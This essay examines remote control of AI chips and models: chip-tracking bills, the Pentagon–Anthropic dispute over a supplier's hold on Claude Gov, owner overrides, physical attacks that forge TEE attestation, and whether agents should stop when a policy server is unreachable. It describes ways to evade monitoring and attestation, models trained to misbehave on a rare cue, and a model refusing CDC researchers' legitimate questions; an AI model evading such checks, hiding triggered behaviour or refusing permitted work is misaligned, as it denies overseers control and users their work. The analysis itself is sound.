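If it becomes law, the Act will help officials find a diverted chip, but it won't let them switch the chip off. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the draft bill avoided mandatory kill switches and banned any feature that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also excluded consumer hardware.

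| | Timing a chip's reply | Fleet Intelligence | Offline licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule-maker learns | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Which chips a customer has and where they are | That somebody has asked for a licence for this chip |
| What happens to a smuggled chip | It keeps working | It keeps working | It stops when its licences run out |
| Does the chip need a connection? | Yes, for every check | Yes, to send reports | No |
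| State of development in 2026 | Demonstrated on H100 chips | In use on more than 100,000 chips | Designs without a working prototype, by Ansari's rating |

After a location check finds a missing chip, someone still has to act. In a cooperative country, officials can seize the chip or block further sales to its owner. Once the chip is in China, American officials can do little except cut off the company that let it go, which may already have closed. Ansari describes region locking, which combines location checks with permits by making a chip stop working if it can't prove where it is.

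Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and one of the Act's sponsors, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Act includes only the tracking. Infobae reports that Foster will propose a stricter bill in 2027, under which every advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it comes online. That would require licensing hardware, which Ansari expects to take years to develop and deploy.

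## The case against giving outsiders a hold on local AI

A regulator that can license chips can also refuse a licence to a hospital, a newspaper or a whole country. A company that sends settings to its customers' machines, or releases the key to an encrypted model, has a weaker version of this power. Opponents of remote enforcement argue that nobody can confine such a power to its intended use. Whoever can restrict a machine remotely can often disable it too, and may be able to watch what it does.

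Giving outsiders control over local AI can go wrong even if they mean well. A government can order a company to use its controls against a customer, or new owners can buy the company and change its policies. An AI chip stays in use for years, so its buyer has to trust both the people who run the policy server today and everyone who may run it later. An attacker who takes over the server gets the same powers as its operators.

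The owner also bears most of the harm when a permit is wrongly withheld. Suppose a hospital uses a local model to read scans, and the model's permit lapses because of a billing dispute. The hospital loses the model and its patients wait, while the supplier loses one customer at most. Whoever controls the permit therefore has little to lose from a wrong decision. Many people also run AI on their own machines to avoid depending on somebody else's server, and a remote hold brings that dependence back.

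Buyers who dislike a supplier's terms can go elsewhere for a coding agent, because there are many competitors. That defence of the supplier is weak for advanced AI chips, where Nvidia dominates. In 2026 the US military, one of the world's most powerful customers, decided that it couldn't accept a supplier's hold on its AI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of what followed.

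The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

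In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

The Pentagon's distrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company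 had no objection to that use.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on 3 March under two laws.

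Michael gave his reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". But on 4 March, two days after the date on the memorandum, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In its reply, quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon repeated that the company could disable or alter its model if it felt someone was crossing its "red lines". On 22 April Anthropic answered that it couldn't manipulate Claude once the model was on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. It said it had no back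 door and no remote "kill switch".

Judge Lin accepted that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model, or read its prompts, after delivering it to the Pentagon or its main contractor. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one, and the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. The evidence for these facts came from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome, but the government offered nothing to rebut it and by August had retreated from its claim about back doors.

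### Two courts, two answers

Judge Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law she applied concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found no sign that Anthropic planned to do this and concluded that the government was punishing it for public criticism.

Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive.

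*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report from the small news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the majority's reply on the kill switch. The majority said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this reasoning, the Pentagon will need newer models, and each one gives the supplier another chance to build in its preferences.

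The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The refusals are weak evidence for that fear, because the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

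Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded from the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", that "manipulate" means something deceptive. That meaning would not cover a supplier that openly states its restrictions and enforces them honestly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, both decisions stand. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*,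 defence contractors should treat the surviving designation as an active requirement.

The government's side won with a broad version of the argument against outside control. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. That argument covers much more than remote switches. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another law firm, asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer over unpaid bills would also count as a risk.

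The threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that a government may try to compel an AI company to change its terms within days. If Anthropic had been able to shut down Claude on other customers' machines, officials could have put similar pressure on it to do so.

### Rules without a remote switch

A supplier that can't reach the machine has three ways left to limit its use: the contract, tests before delivery and the model's training.

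Only the contract protected Anthropic's two prohibitions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. If an officer used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, the company would find out only if somebody told it. It could then sue, end the contract or refuse to supply the next version, but the installed model would keep working.

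A customer can see even a written limit as a veto. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. He called this an "approval role" in operational decisions. This arrangement resembles one in which an agent must ask a server before each action. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

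Tests before delivery mainly protect the customer from the supplier. The Pentagon and the cloud providers give each model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The government didn't explain why the tests would miss a hidden bias. One possible reason is that a supplier could train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a rare cue, and no tester can try every prompt. But any supplier could do that, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

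Of the three, only training still has an effect at the moment of use. A model that has learned to refuse certain requests will refuse them on a closed network too. The method is crude because the model usually can't check whether a user has the authority they claim. The supplier also can't correct a mistaken refusal without delivering a new model. A customer who wants no refusals will treat them as a defect, as the Pentagon did.

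OpenAI agreed to supply the US military after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. In an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei called the "safety layer" reportedly in that agreement "safety theater". He ran a rival company that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his verdict is weak evidence. The value of any such layer depends on who runs it. A customer that runs the layer can turn it off. A supplier that keeps the model and its safeguards on its own servers can refuse requests or withdraw the service, so it can enforce its rules more strongly than Anthropic could, but that also gives it the power Michael said he feared.

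### Back doors in chips

When the United States sells chips abroad, it is the outsider. The Chip Security Act would help American officials learn where an exported chip has gone, and a foreign buyer may worry about what else those officials could learn or do.

TRT World reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether location features in its chips could act as back doors that give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies this. The report gives no evidence that a back door exists, but buyers would find Nvidia's denial hard to check because the chips are so complex. The regulator isn't neutral, since China is investing heavily in its own chips and gains if buyers distrust American ones.

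Even unfounded suspicion can lose a seller business. After Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would allow companies to buy it. If a control drives buyers to other suppliers, it also no longer applies to them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, objected on practical grounds in March 2026, calling the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this".

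They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it. Foster also wants a stricter law, so he has a reason to stress that the technology is ready. His account is still plausible, given the demonstrations on H100 chips. But the association has a point about testing, because the reports of those demonstrations don't cover hostile owners.

The feasibility of location checks doesn't address the Chinese regulator's concern, though. If the checks are easy to build, a buyer has more reason to wonder what else the maker could build.

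### Trusted computing and the owner override

Computer users had a similar argument in the early 2000s. A group of companies including Intel, IBM and Microsoft was designing a security chip for personal computers under the name "trusted computing". The chip would offer an early form of remote attestation.

Critics saw that a music shop or a website could then refuse to deal with any computer that didn't run software it approved. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned in his *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that software companies could use such systems to lock in their customers, and that others could use them to censor documents remotely.

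Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a narrower objection in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003). He thought most of the proposed features could help owners protect their computers, but he opposed attestation that works against the owner, because it lets a distant company find out whether the owner has changed the software and punish them for it.

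His remedy was the owner override. An owner who is physically at the computer could tell the chip to sign a report describing software of the owner's choice instead of the software that is running. Malware and remote attackers couldn't do this, so an owner could still use attestation to detect tampering. But an outside company could no longer use the report to dictate what the owner runs. The industry didn't include the idea in its standard for security chips.

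On a company laptop, the override would barely weaken remote enforcement. The employer owns the machine and could keep the override for itself, for example behind a password that the developer doesn't have. The server would still detect a modified agent.

An owner override would defeat restrictions that are meant to bind the owner. Suppose a model's maker releases a decryption key only to approved software in a TEE on a customer's server. With an override, the customer could load modified software, make the processor attest that it was the approved version, and receive the key. An export regulator that relied on attestation to check a chip's past licences would have the same problem.

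The override can't serve as a compromise between owners and outside rule-makers because it gives the owner the final decision, as Schoen intended. A model's maker can reply that it owns the model even if it doesn't own the computer, and that nobody has to accept its terms. That reply is persuasive when customers can choose among several good models, some with published weights, but much less so for chips that only one company sells.

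### Whether a narrow mechanism is different

Supporters of chip controls say critics confuse location checks, which are public and do one job, with back doors, which give secret, general access. TRT World reports that security specialists think location checks are possible without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data.

The table applies this distinction to four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Can the outsider stop the work? | What the outsider learns | How an update or new rule could widen it |
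|---|---|---|---|
| Timing a chip's reply | No | The chip's greatest possible distance from a server | Firmware could halt the chip after a failed check |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | No, according to Nvidia | Location, inventory, power use, faults and configuration | The program could collect more |
| Offline licence | Yes, by refusing the next one | Whatever the owner puts in the application | The regulator could add conditions |
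| Claude Code's server-managed settings | Yes, for actions by the agent | What the settings tell the program to report | Little is needed, as they can already include commands |

Timing a chip's reply comes closest to what supporters describe. The owner can watch the traffic to confirm that only the signed reply leaves. An offline licence reveals even less, since the chip needs no connection, but it can stop a data centre. A narrow mechanism can therefore still do the owner great harm. Claude Code's settings are the broadest of the four mechanisms.

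Inspection helps most with software. If a maker publishes the source code of a monitoring program, the owner can read it and check that the installed copy matches. But few owners can examine a chip's circuits, and the maker can replace the firmware they inspected with a new version. If an update adds a power that wasn't disclosed at the sale, rollback protection stops owners from returning to the old version. Their only defence is to refuse the update, and Petrie has suggested that governments could compel owners to install one.

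Legal limits can make up for some of this. An American company could go to court to enforce the draft Chip Security Act's ban on disabling chips without due process. But the controls are meant to stop Chinese buyers, who would have to trust American judges to protect them from American officials.

Claude Gov's monitor was about as narrow as a safeguard can be, since it only recorded scores that its maker couldn't see. That didn't reassure the Pentagon, which doubted the company that would train the next model. An owner can inspect a mechanism to see what it does now, but still has to trust whoever supplies the next version.

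## Whether a proof can be trusted when the machine's owner is the adversary

A rule-maker that relies on remote attestation has to worry about the machine's owner, because its evidence comes from a machine that the owner holds. The Pentagon had the reverse worry, about a supplier's control over software that ran on the Pentagon's own networks.

Supporters and critics agree that attestation usually exposes a dishonest administrator who loads a modified agent. They disagree about whether it works against an owner who can open the case. Chip makers design their server products assuming nobody will, but a rule-maker who wants to bind a customer or a foreign government can't assume that.

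### Whom the chip makers promise to stop

Most server TEEs come from Intel and AMD. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. A program called the hypervisor runs the virtual machines and, without a TEE, can read everything inside them.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to the technology, explains that AMD's design treats the hypervisor as hostile. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives, and it detects attempts to swap or replay the contents. But the design assumes that whoever houses the server won't attack the hardware. In a cloud data centre, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the server, so customers who don't trust its software must still trust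 it not to attack the hardware.

Researchers who build on these products tend to make the same assumption. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting to the properties of large AI models, assumes an adversary who controls the host machine, but leaves out attacks on the memory connections and the physical swapping of GPUs.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for the customers these products were designed for. A bank that rents a server mostly fears a hacked hypervisor or a prying employee, and locks and guards already protect against physical attacks. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a press report, nevertheless blames companies large and small for "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" about what TEEs can do. The exclusion matters more for remote enforcement than for a bank, because the rules may be meant to constrain the machine's owner, who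 has physical access to it.

### The attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on server TEEs. In each, someone with physical access to the machine fits extra hardware to its memory.

| Attack | Researchers | Products affected | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors, and AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and changing memory protected by SGX, and undermining SEV-SNP's protection of virtual machines |
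| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Extracting a key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix | Intel SGX and TDX on later Xeon processors, AMD SEV-SNP and, indirectly, Nvidia's protection for GPUs | Extracting signing keys, in some cases from fully updated machines |

The equipment for TEE.fail cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), while earlier estimates for this kind of equipment were around $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, which builds a blockchain network on TEEs, gives a cost for WireTap similar to TEE.fail's. It puts the time at under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail.

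A stolen signing key does more damage than a single leaked file, because whoever has it can write a report with any measurement and sign it as a genuine chip would. TEE.fail forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard check gave it the highest level of trust. WireTap used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain, and obtained a secret shared by its machines. In the laptop example, an employer that releases a model's key after attestation would, if given a forged report, send the key to an ordinary program that applies no rules.

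Nvidia's newer GPUs have their own attestation, but a checker reads the GPU's report together with one from the server's main processor. TEE.fail showed that keys stolen from the processor let an attacker pass the combined check and run AI work on the GPU without protection.

The attacks didn't change the makers' positions. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, as the company had said of the two earlier ones. In a reply to those, Intel said it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and wouldn't issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It also pointed to a feature on newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

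AMD took the same position. Its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company plans no fixes. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report from a team that included researchers from KU Leuven and Birmingham. By contrast, when researchers found a flaw that a malicious hypervisor could use, AMD assigned it a CVE and announced fixes in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*.

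AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access. AMD released fixes for it in December 2025, even though the attack falls outside the company's threat model. AMD could fix that flaw in firmware, but the weakness behind WireTap and TEE.fail is in the circuits that encrypt memory, so removing it takes new processors. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for them.

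### What a genuine report leaves open

Proof-of-Guardrail warns that even an unforged report isn't evidence that the software works well, and Asad and colleagues add that a program with a back door would also get a valid report.

The attestation report also describes the software only as it was at launch. Suppose the employer's enforcement software has a flaw in the code that reads files. An hour after starting, the agent opens a malicious document, and the attacker takes control of the software inside the TEE. If the employer then sends a new nonce, it gets a fresh, correctly signed report with the approved measurement, because the measurement was taken before the attack. Frequent checks therefore don't catch this. A monitor that watches the running software might, but an attacker already inside may be able to interfere with it.

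The measurement may leave out some of what the software loads. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the host machine supplies configuration tables that the operating system inside a virtual machine runs as code, and Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for them. Researchers have used such tables to break into a protected AMD virtual machine. Google also publishes its firmware as a compiled file without the source code, according to the post, so customers can confirm which file they have but can't easily tell what it does.

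A proof also depends on the chip maker's keys and firmware. AMD disclosed in a bulletin that its processors improperly checked signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions built into a processor. An administrator could have loaded malicious microcode and read or altered a protected virtual machine without opening the case. The attestation report shows whether a machine has the fix, so a checker should refuse machines without it. Asad and colleagues report that, on the first generation of SEV-SNP processors, researchers combined firmware flaws to extract the secret from which the signing keys derive, which made it possible to forge attestation reports.

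The chipmaker could also forge reports if it kept the necessary secrets. Sakurai notes that the maker knows either the signing key or the secret behind it. The Ritual engineer suggests that a government could order Intel or AMD to hand over such material, but calls this speculative. In the United States, the order could be a national security letter, which demands records and bars the recipient from disclosing the demand. More than 11,000 were issued in 2023, and the engineer thinks a cloud company is an easier target than a chipmaker.

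Finally, a report covers only the machine that produced it. Even if every approved server produces valid reports, the customer may have other machines, or someone may be running a leaked copy of the model elsewhere.

### A laptop, a rented server and a hostile state's data centre

How much these gaps matter depends on where the machine is. In the table, the rule-maker is the employer for the first two machines and a foreign government or treaty body for the third.

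| | Company laptop | Rented server | Hostile state's data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone other than the adversary guard the hardware? | No, the developer takes it home | Yes, the cloud company | No |
| Can attestation cover the model on a GPU? | Not on consumer graphics cards | Yes, on recent data-centre GPUs | Yes, on recent data-centre GPUs |
| Do both sides trust the chip maker? | Usually | Usually, unless a government compels it | Often not |
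| Does the rule-maker know of every relevant machine? | Only those it issued | Only those it rents | No |
| Value of a valid report | Good against malware and casual changes | Good, if the report also shows whose machine it is | Low without inspections |

The laptop has the weakest hardware support. Intel once sold a version of SGX for consumer computers. Sakurai notes that it resisted this class of attack because its encryption changed with every write, but Intel has discontinued that version, partly because it was slow. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation works only on data-centre GPUs, not consumer cards. If the developer's local model runs on the laptop's graphics card, its weights are outside any attested area.

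Darkbloom, from the company Eigen Labs, runs models on other people's Macs and relies on Apple's security chip and the operating system to keep the owner out. The Ritual engineer likens the strength of this barrier to that of a hardened container, which is a software partition, and considers it much weaker than encrypted memory.

A valid attestation report from a laptop is still useful to an employer. With attestation, a developer who wants to get around the rules has to attack the hardware instead of just editing a program. Few employees have a reason to do that and risk dismissal for files they may be allowed to read anyway. An employer that keeps something much more valuable on the laptop, such as an unpublished model, should not count on the same reluctance.

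On a rented server, the developer may administer the virtual machine, but a cloud company keeps the physical machine behind guards and biometric locks and has little interest in helping one customer's employee cheat. Renting therefore satisfies the chip makers' assumption, and it also brings better hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that covers several GPUs at once and encrypts the links between them, whereas Ansari's survey, published in April 2026, still listed the lack of multi-GPU support as the main limit on attesting large models.

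An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the server is, so an attacker could run the same software on a machine at home and present its report as coming from the cloud. Sakurai's TEE Anchor closes this gap with a second certificate. The data centre's operator reads each processor's permanent identifier and signs a certificate for it. A checker verifies the usual report, then looks for the processor's identifier in the operator's certificates. A report from a home machine fails because the operator hasn't certified its processor. Forging reports with a key stolen from that machine also fails, because the chip maker has tied the key to that processor.

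The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's prototype. The tests measured speed and didn't include attempts to defeat the system. The Arm version ran on an emulator because the hardware wasn't available. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers one to cloud companies. Trust in all of them depends on whether the certifying company guards its building. An insider with 15 minutes alone beside the server could still defeat the TEE, and Sakurai leaves that case out of scope.

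In a hostile state's data centre, the guards work for the adversary, and a certificate that the machine belongs to that state is accurate but provides no safeguard. Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers. Commercial companies mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government can attack individual chips with commercially available equipment. Governments have laboratories that can take a chip apart, and they may be able to plant a back door during manufacturing, which would affect a whole production run.

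Trust in the chip maker also becomes a diplomatic problem. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training runs and to prove compliance with attestation. Nearly all the chips would come from American designers. China would have to accept reports from American data centres signed with private keys that American companies may hold, and it could reasonably worry that Washington could forge them. It would also have to trust that nobody could fabricate a report of a violation at a Chinese data centre.

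### Defending one secret or counting many machines

Ansari's main reply to the physical attacks is that breakable hardware is good enough if it makes cheating cost companies and criminals more than complying would, and leaves evidence when a government cheats. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a government, to take apart thousands of chips one by one.

Whether a high cost of attacking each machine is enough protection depends on what the attestation is for. If a treaty body counts training runs, a state that wants to hide a large one has to make many machines send false reports, so a higher cost per machine protects the whole arrangement. If a company releases the key to an encrypted model, the customer only has to defeat one machine to get the model. Adding machines that hold the key makes this worse, because the customer can steal it from any of them.

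The physical attacks of 2025 also weaken the argument about numbers. Ansari had in mind laboratory work on individual chips, which is slow. Suppose a state holds 100,000 AI chips in 12,500 servers, and an attack takes 15 minutes per server, as reported for TEE.fail. The total is

12,500 × 0.25 hours = 3,125 hours,

or about a year and a half of work for one technician, with equipment that can be used again. A state could easily afford that. The estimate is rough, because nobody has shown that the attack works as quickly on the ten-thousandth server as on the first, and the state would also have to keep thousands of forged reports consistent with one another. It also says nothing about licences that a chip checks entirely within itself, since these attacks read data on its way to and from separate memory.

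### Enclosures, inspections and replacement keys

One proposal is to seal the chip and whatever checks it in a tamper-evident enclosure. Opening the enclosure would erase the secrets inside and could burn fuses that permanently disable the chip. An inspector could later see that it had been opened. Ansari quotes the designers of one such scheme as saying that early versions may have to compromise on security and that reaching a high standard could take several years. No working version exists for AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against attackers "up to and including state-level actors" among the open problems.

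Inspections are more familiar, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long combined visits to nuclear sites with records of declared material, cameras and satellite images. Ansari cites one assessment that found no technological obstacle to periodic inspections of data centres, and another that judged the most demanding audits not yet feasible. Those audits would involve visits at short notice, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring.

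Inspectors wouldn't have to open every server. If 1% of the 12,500 servers have been altered and inspectors open 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

If the state altered only one server, to steal a model's key, the chance that inspectors would open it falls to 300 in 12,500, or 2.4%. Inspections are therefore better suited to enforcing the treaty than to protecting the encrypted model. The 95% also assumes that inspectors can recognize an altered server. The hardware used in the 2025 attacks can be removed once the attacker has the key, so without an enclosure that records the intrusion, inspectors might open the right server and find no sign of tampering.

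Neither measure finds machines that the state never declared. Ansari suggests looking for those through electricity use, infrared images of waste heat, and records of chip sales. Training the open model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would hardly show in the consumption of a large data centre. Very large training runs would be much harder to hide, but nobody has published how often power monitoring misclassifies a weather simulation as AI training.

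Replacing leaked keys is the only response that has been tested publicly. The TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded in November 2025 by adding the key to its list of revoked certificates and asking everyone who checks reports to download the new list. It warned that a sample tool supplied with the bot would still accept the fakes because it used an old copy of the list.

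The episode shows that revocation works when the maker knows which key has leaked and checkers update their lists. The researchers made this leak public, but a state that stole a key would keep quiet and use it sparingly. A data-centre company that suspects one of its machines can withdraw its own certificate without waiting for the chip maker, which Sakurai claims as an advantage of TEE Anchor. Neither remedy helps an owner whose model has already been stolen.

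### What would settle the dispute

The dispute is partly about the cost of defeating each additional chip, which nobody has measured independently. The fall in equipment cost from $170,000 to under $1,000 shows that estimates are unreliable until somebody has tried the attack. Chip makers have a reason to estimate high, and the reported costs of successful attacks come from the researchers who carried them out.

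A useful trial would give several independent teams the same hardware to attack, some of it in a tamper-evident enclosure, and record the cost of the first success and of the next hundred. Inspectors who didn't know which machines the teams had attacked would then try to pick them out. If the first success is cheap, owners of valuable models shouldn't release keys to machines in a hostile customer's hands. A treaty could still rely on attestation for the chips its members have declared if the next hundred successes are expensive or if inspectors reliably find the altered machines.

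## Whether a local system should stop when it cannot reach the policy server

Attestation and key release only work while the machine and the rule-maker can exchange messages, and laptops often go offline. Suppose the developer takes the company laptop on an eight-hour flight with no internet. An hour after take-off, the employer finds that a folder of customer records should never have been on the laptop and withdraws the agent's permission to read it, but the change can't reach the laptop. If the agent fails open, it keeps reading the folder and breaks a rule it hasn't received. If it fails closed, it stops working while offline, which is unnecessary on most flights because the rules haven't changed.

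### Why no design avoids the choice

A laptop that is offline during a flight cannot detect whether the employer has withdrawn permission to read a folder. It receives no messages in either case, so its software must behave the same way in both. Reading the folder breaks the new rule if the permission has been withdrawn, and refusing to read it blocks permitted work if it hasn't. Better signatures, clocks or chips don't help, because they can't supply the missing information.

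This is a case of the CAP theorem. The theorem says that during a network partition, when copies of the same data can't communicate, a system can't guarantee both consistency (every copy gives the latest value) and availability (every request gets an answer). A permission stored on the laptop is a copy of an entry on the policy server, so while the two are disconnected, the agent can't both keep acting and guarantee that its rules are current.

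The laptop also can't tell why the link has failed, because no reply arrives whether the cause is a tunnel, a storm, a fault at the hosting company or a deliberate block. This allows two attacks. If the agent fails open, a developer who expects a stricter rule can block the policy server's address and keep the old rule. If it fails closed, anyone who can cut the link can stop the work. Sharma concedes this weakness in EHV, which halts its agents when contact is lost for too long.

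A partial loss of connection is more suspicious than a complete one. On a plane with no internet, the agent can't send data to anyone. If ordinary websites load but the policy server doesn't answer, the agent can still leak data, and somebody may have blocked the server's address. The cause may also be a fault at the server, so a partial loss is only a hint of tampering, but an employer could reasonably set stricter rules for it.

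### The case for stopping

Employers tend to withdraw permissions when something has gone wrong, such as a stolen password or an agent that has started following hidden instructions. The most important withdrawals are therefore urgent, and a system that keeps working as usual after losing contact with the policy server will go on using the old permissions. The person under the rules also usually holds the machine and can disconnect it at will, so if the rules lapse when the connection is lost, that person can avoid them by disconnecting.

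Web browsers show how this can go wrong. A secure website presents a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to that site. If a thief steals the matching secret key, the authority revokes the certificate. For years, browsers checked for revocation by asking the authority's server during the visit, and most opened the page anyway if the server didn't answer.

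The browser makers had good reasons not to require a successful check. The authorities' servers were sometimes slow or down, and a strict check would have made many websites unreachable at those times. Hotel networks often block everything except the sign-in page until a guest signs in, so a strict check could have made that page unreachable too. Although the lenient check worked against accidents, it failed against the thieves it was meant to stop, because a thief using a stolen key generally has to intercept the victim's traffic and can then also discard the browser's request to the authority.

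Chrome stopped making most of these checks in 2012, and browser makers began sending out lists of revoked certificates in advance. The industry has also been shortening the life of certificates, and in 2025 it agreed to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47 by 2029, so that a stolen key stops being useful sooner even if no notice of the theft reaches the browser.

A developer who wants to evade a rule is in a better position than the thief because the developer already controls the laptop's connection.

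### The case for carrying on

Lost connections are common and urgent withdrawals are rare, so a system that stops whenever it cannot reach the policy server will mostly interrupt permitted work. This rule also makes the server a single point of failure for every machine that uses it. Some organisations choose local AI because they work where connections are poor.

Meyer and Larmanjat (2026), writing for Google Cloud in *Disconnected but resilient*, argue that agents on drones, vehicles and industrial machines need to keep working when the connection is cut, with defined degraded modes. An agent that normally uses a large model in the cloud would switch to a smaller one on the device and keep the context of its task. Fixed safety checks between the model and its tools would still block dangerous actions, such as a robot arm moving outside its permitted range. The article is a vendor's advice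 and reports no tests. It also deals mainly with losing access to the cloud model, whereas an agent that loses its policy server may keep working normally under outdated rules.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested how much a cheap disconnected machine can do. They sort deployments into five regimes:

- constant connection to a cloud service
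- local computing with the cloud within reach
- offline work with periodic synchronisation
- no routine connection, with updates through controlled channels
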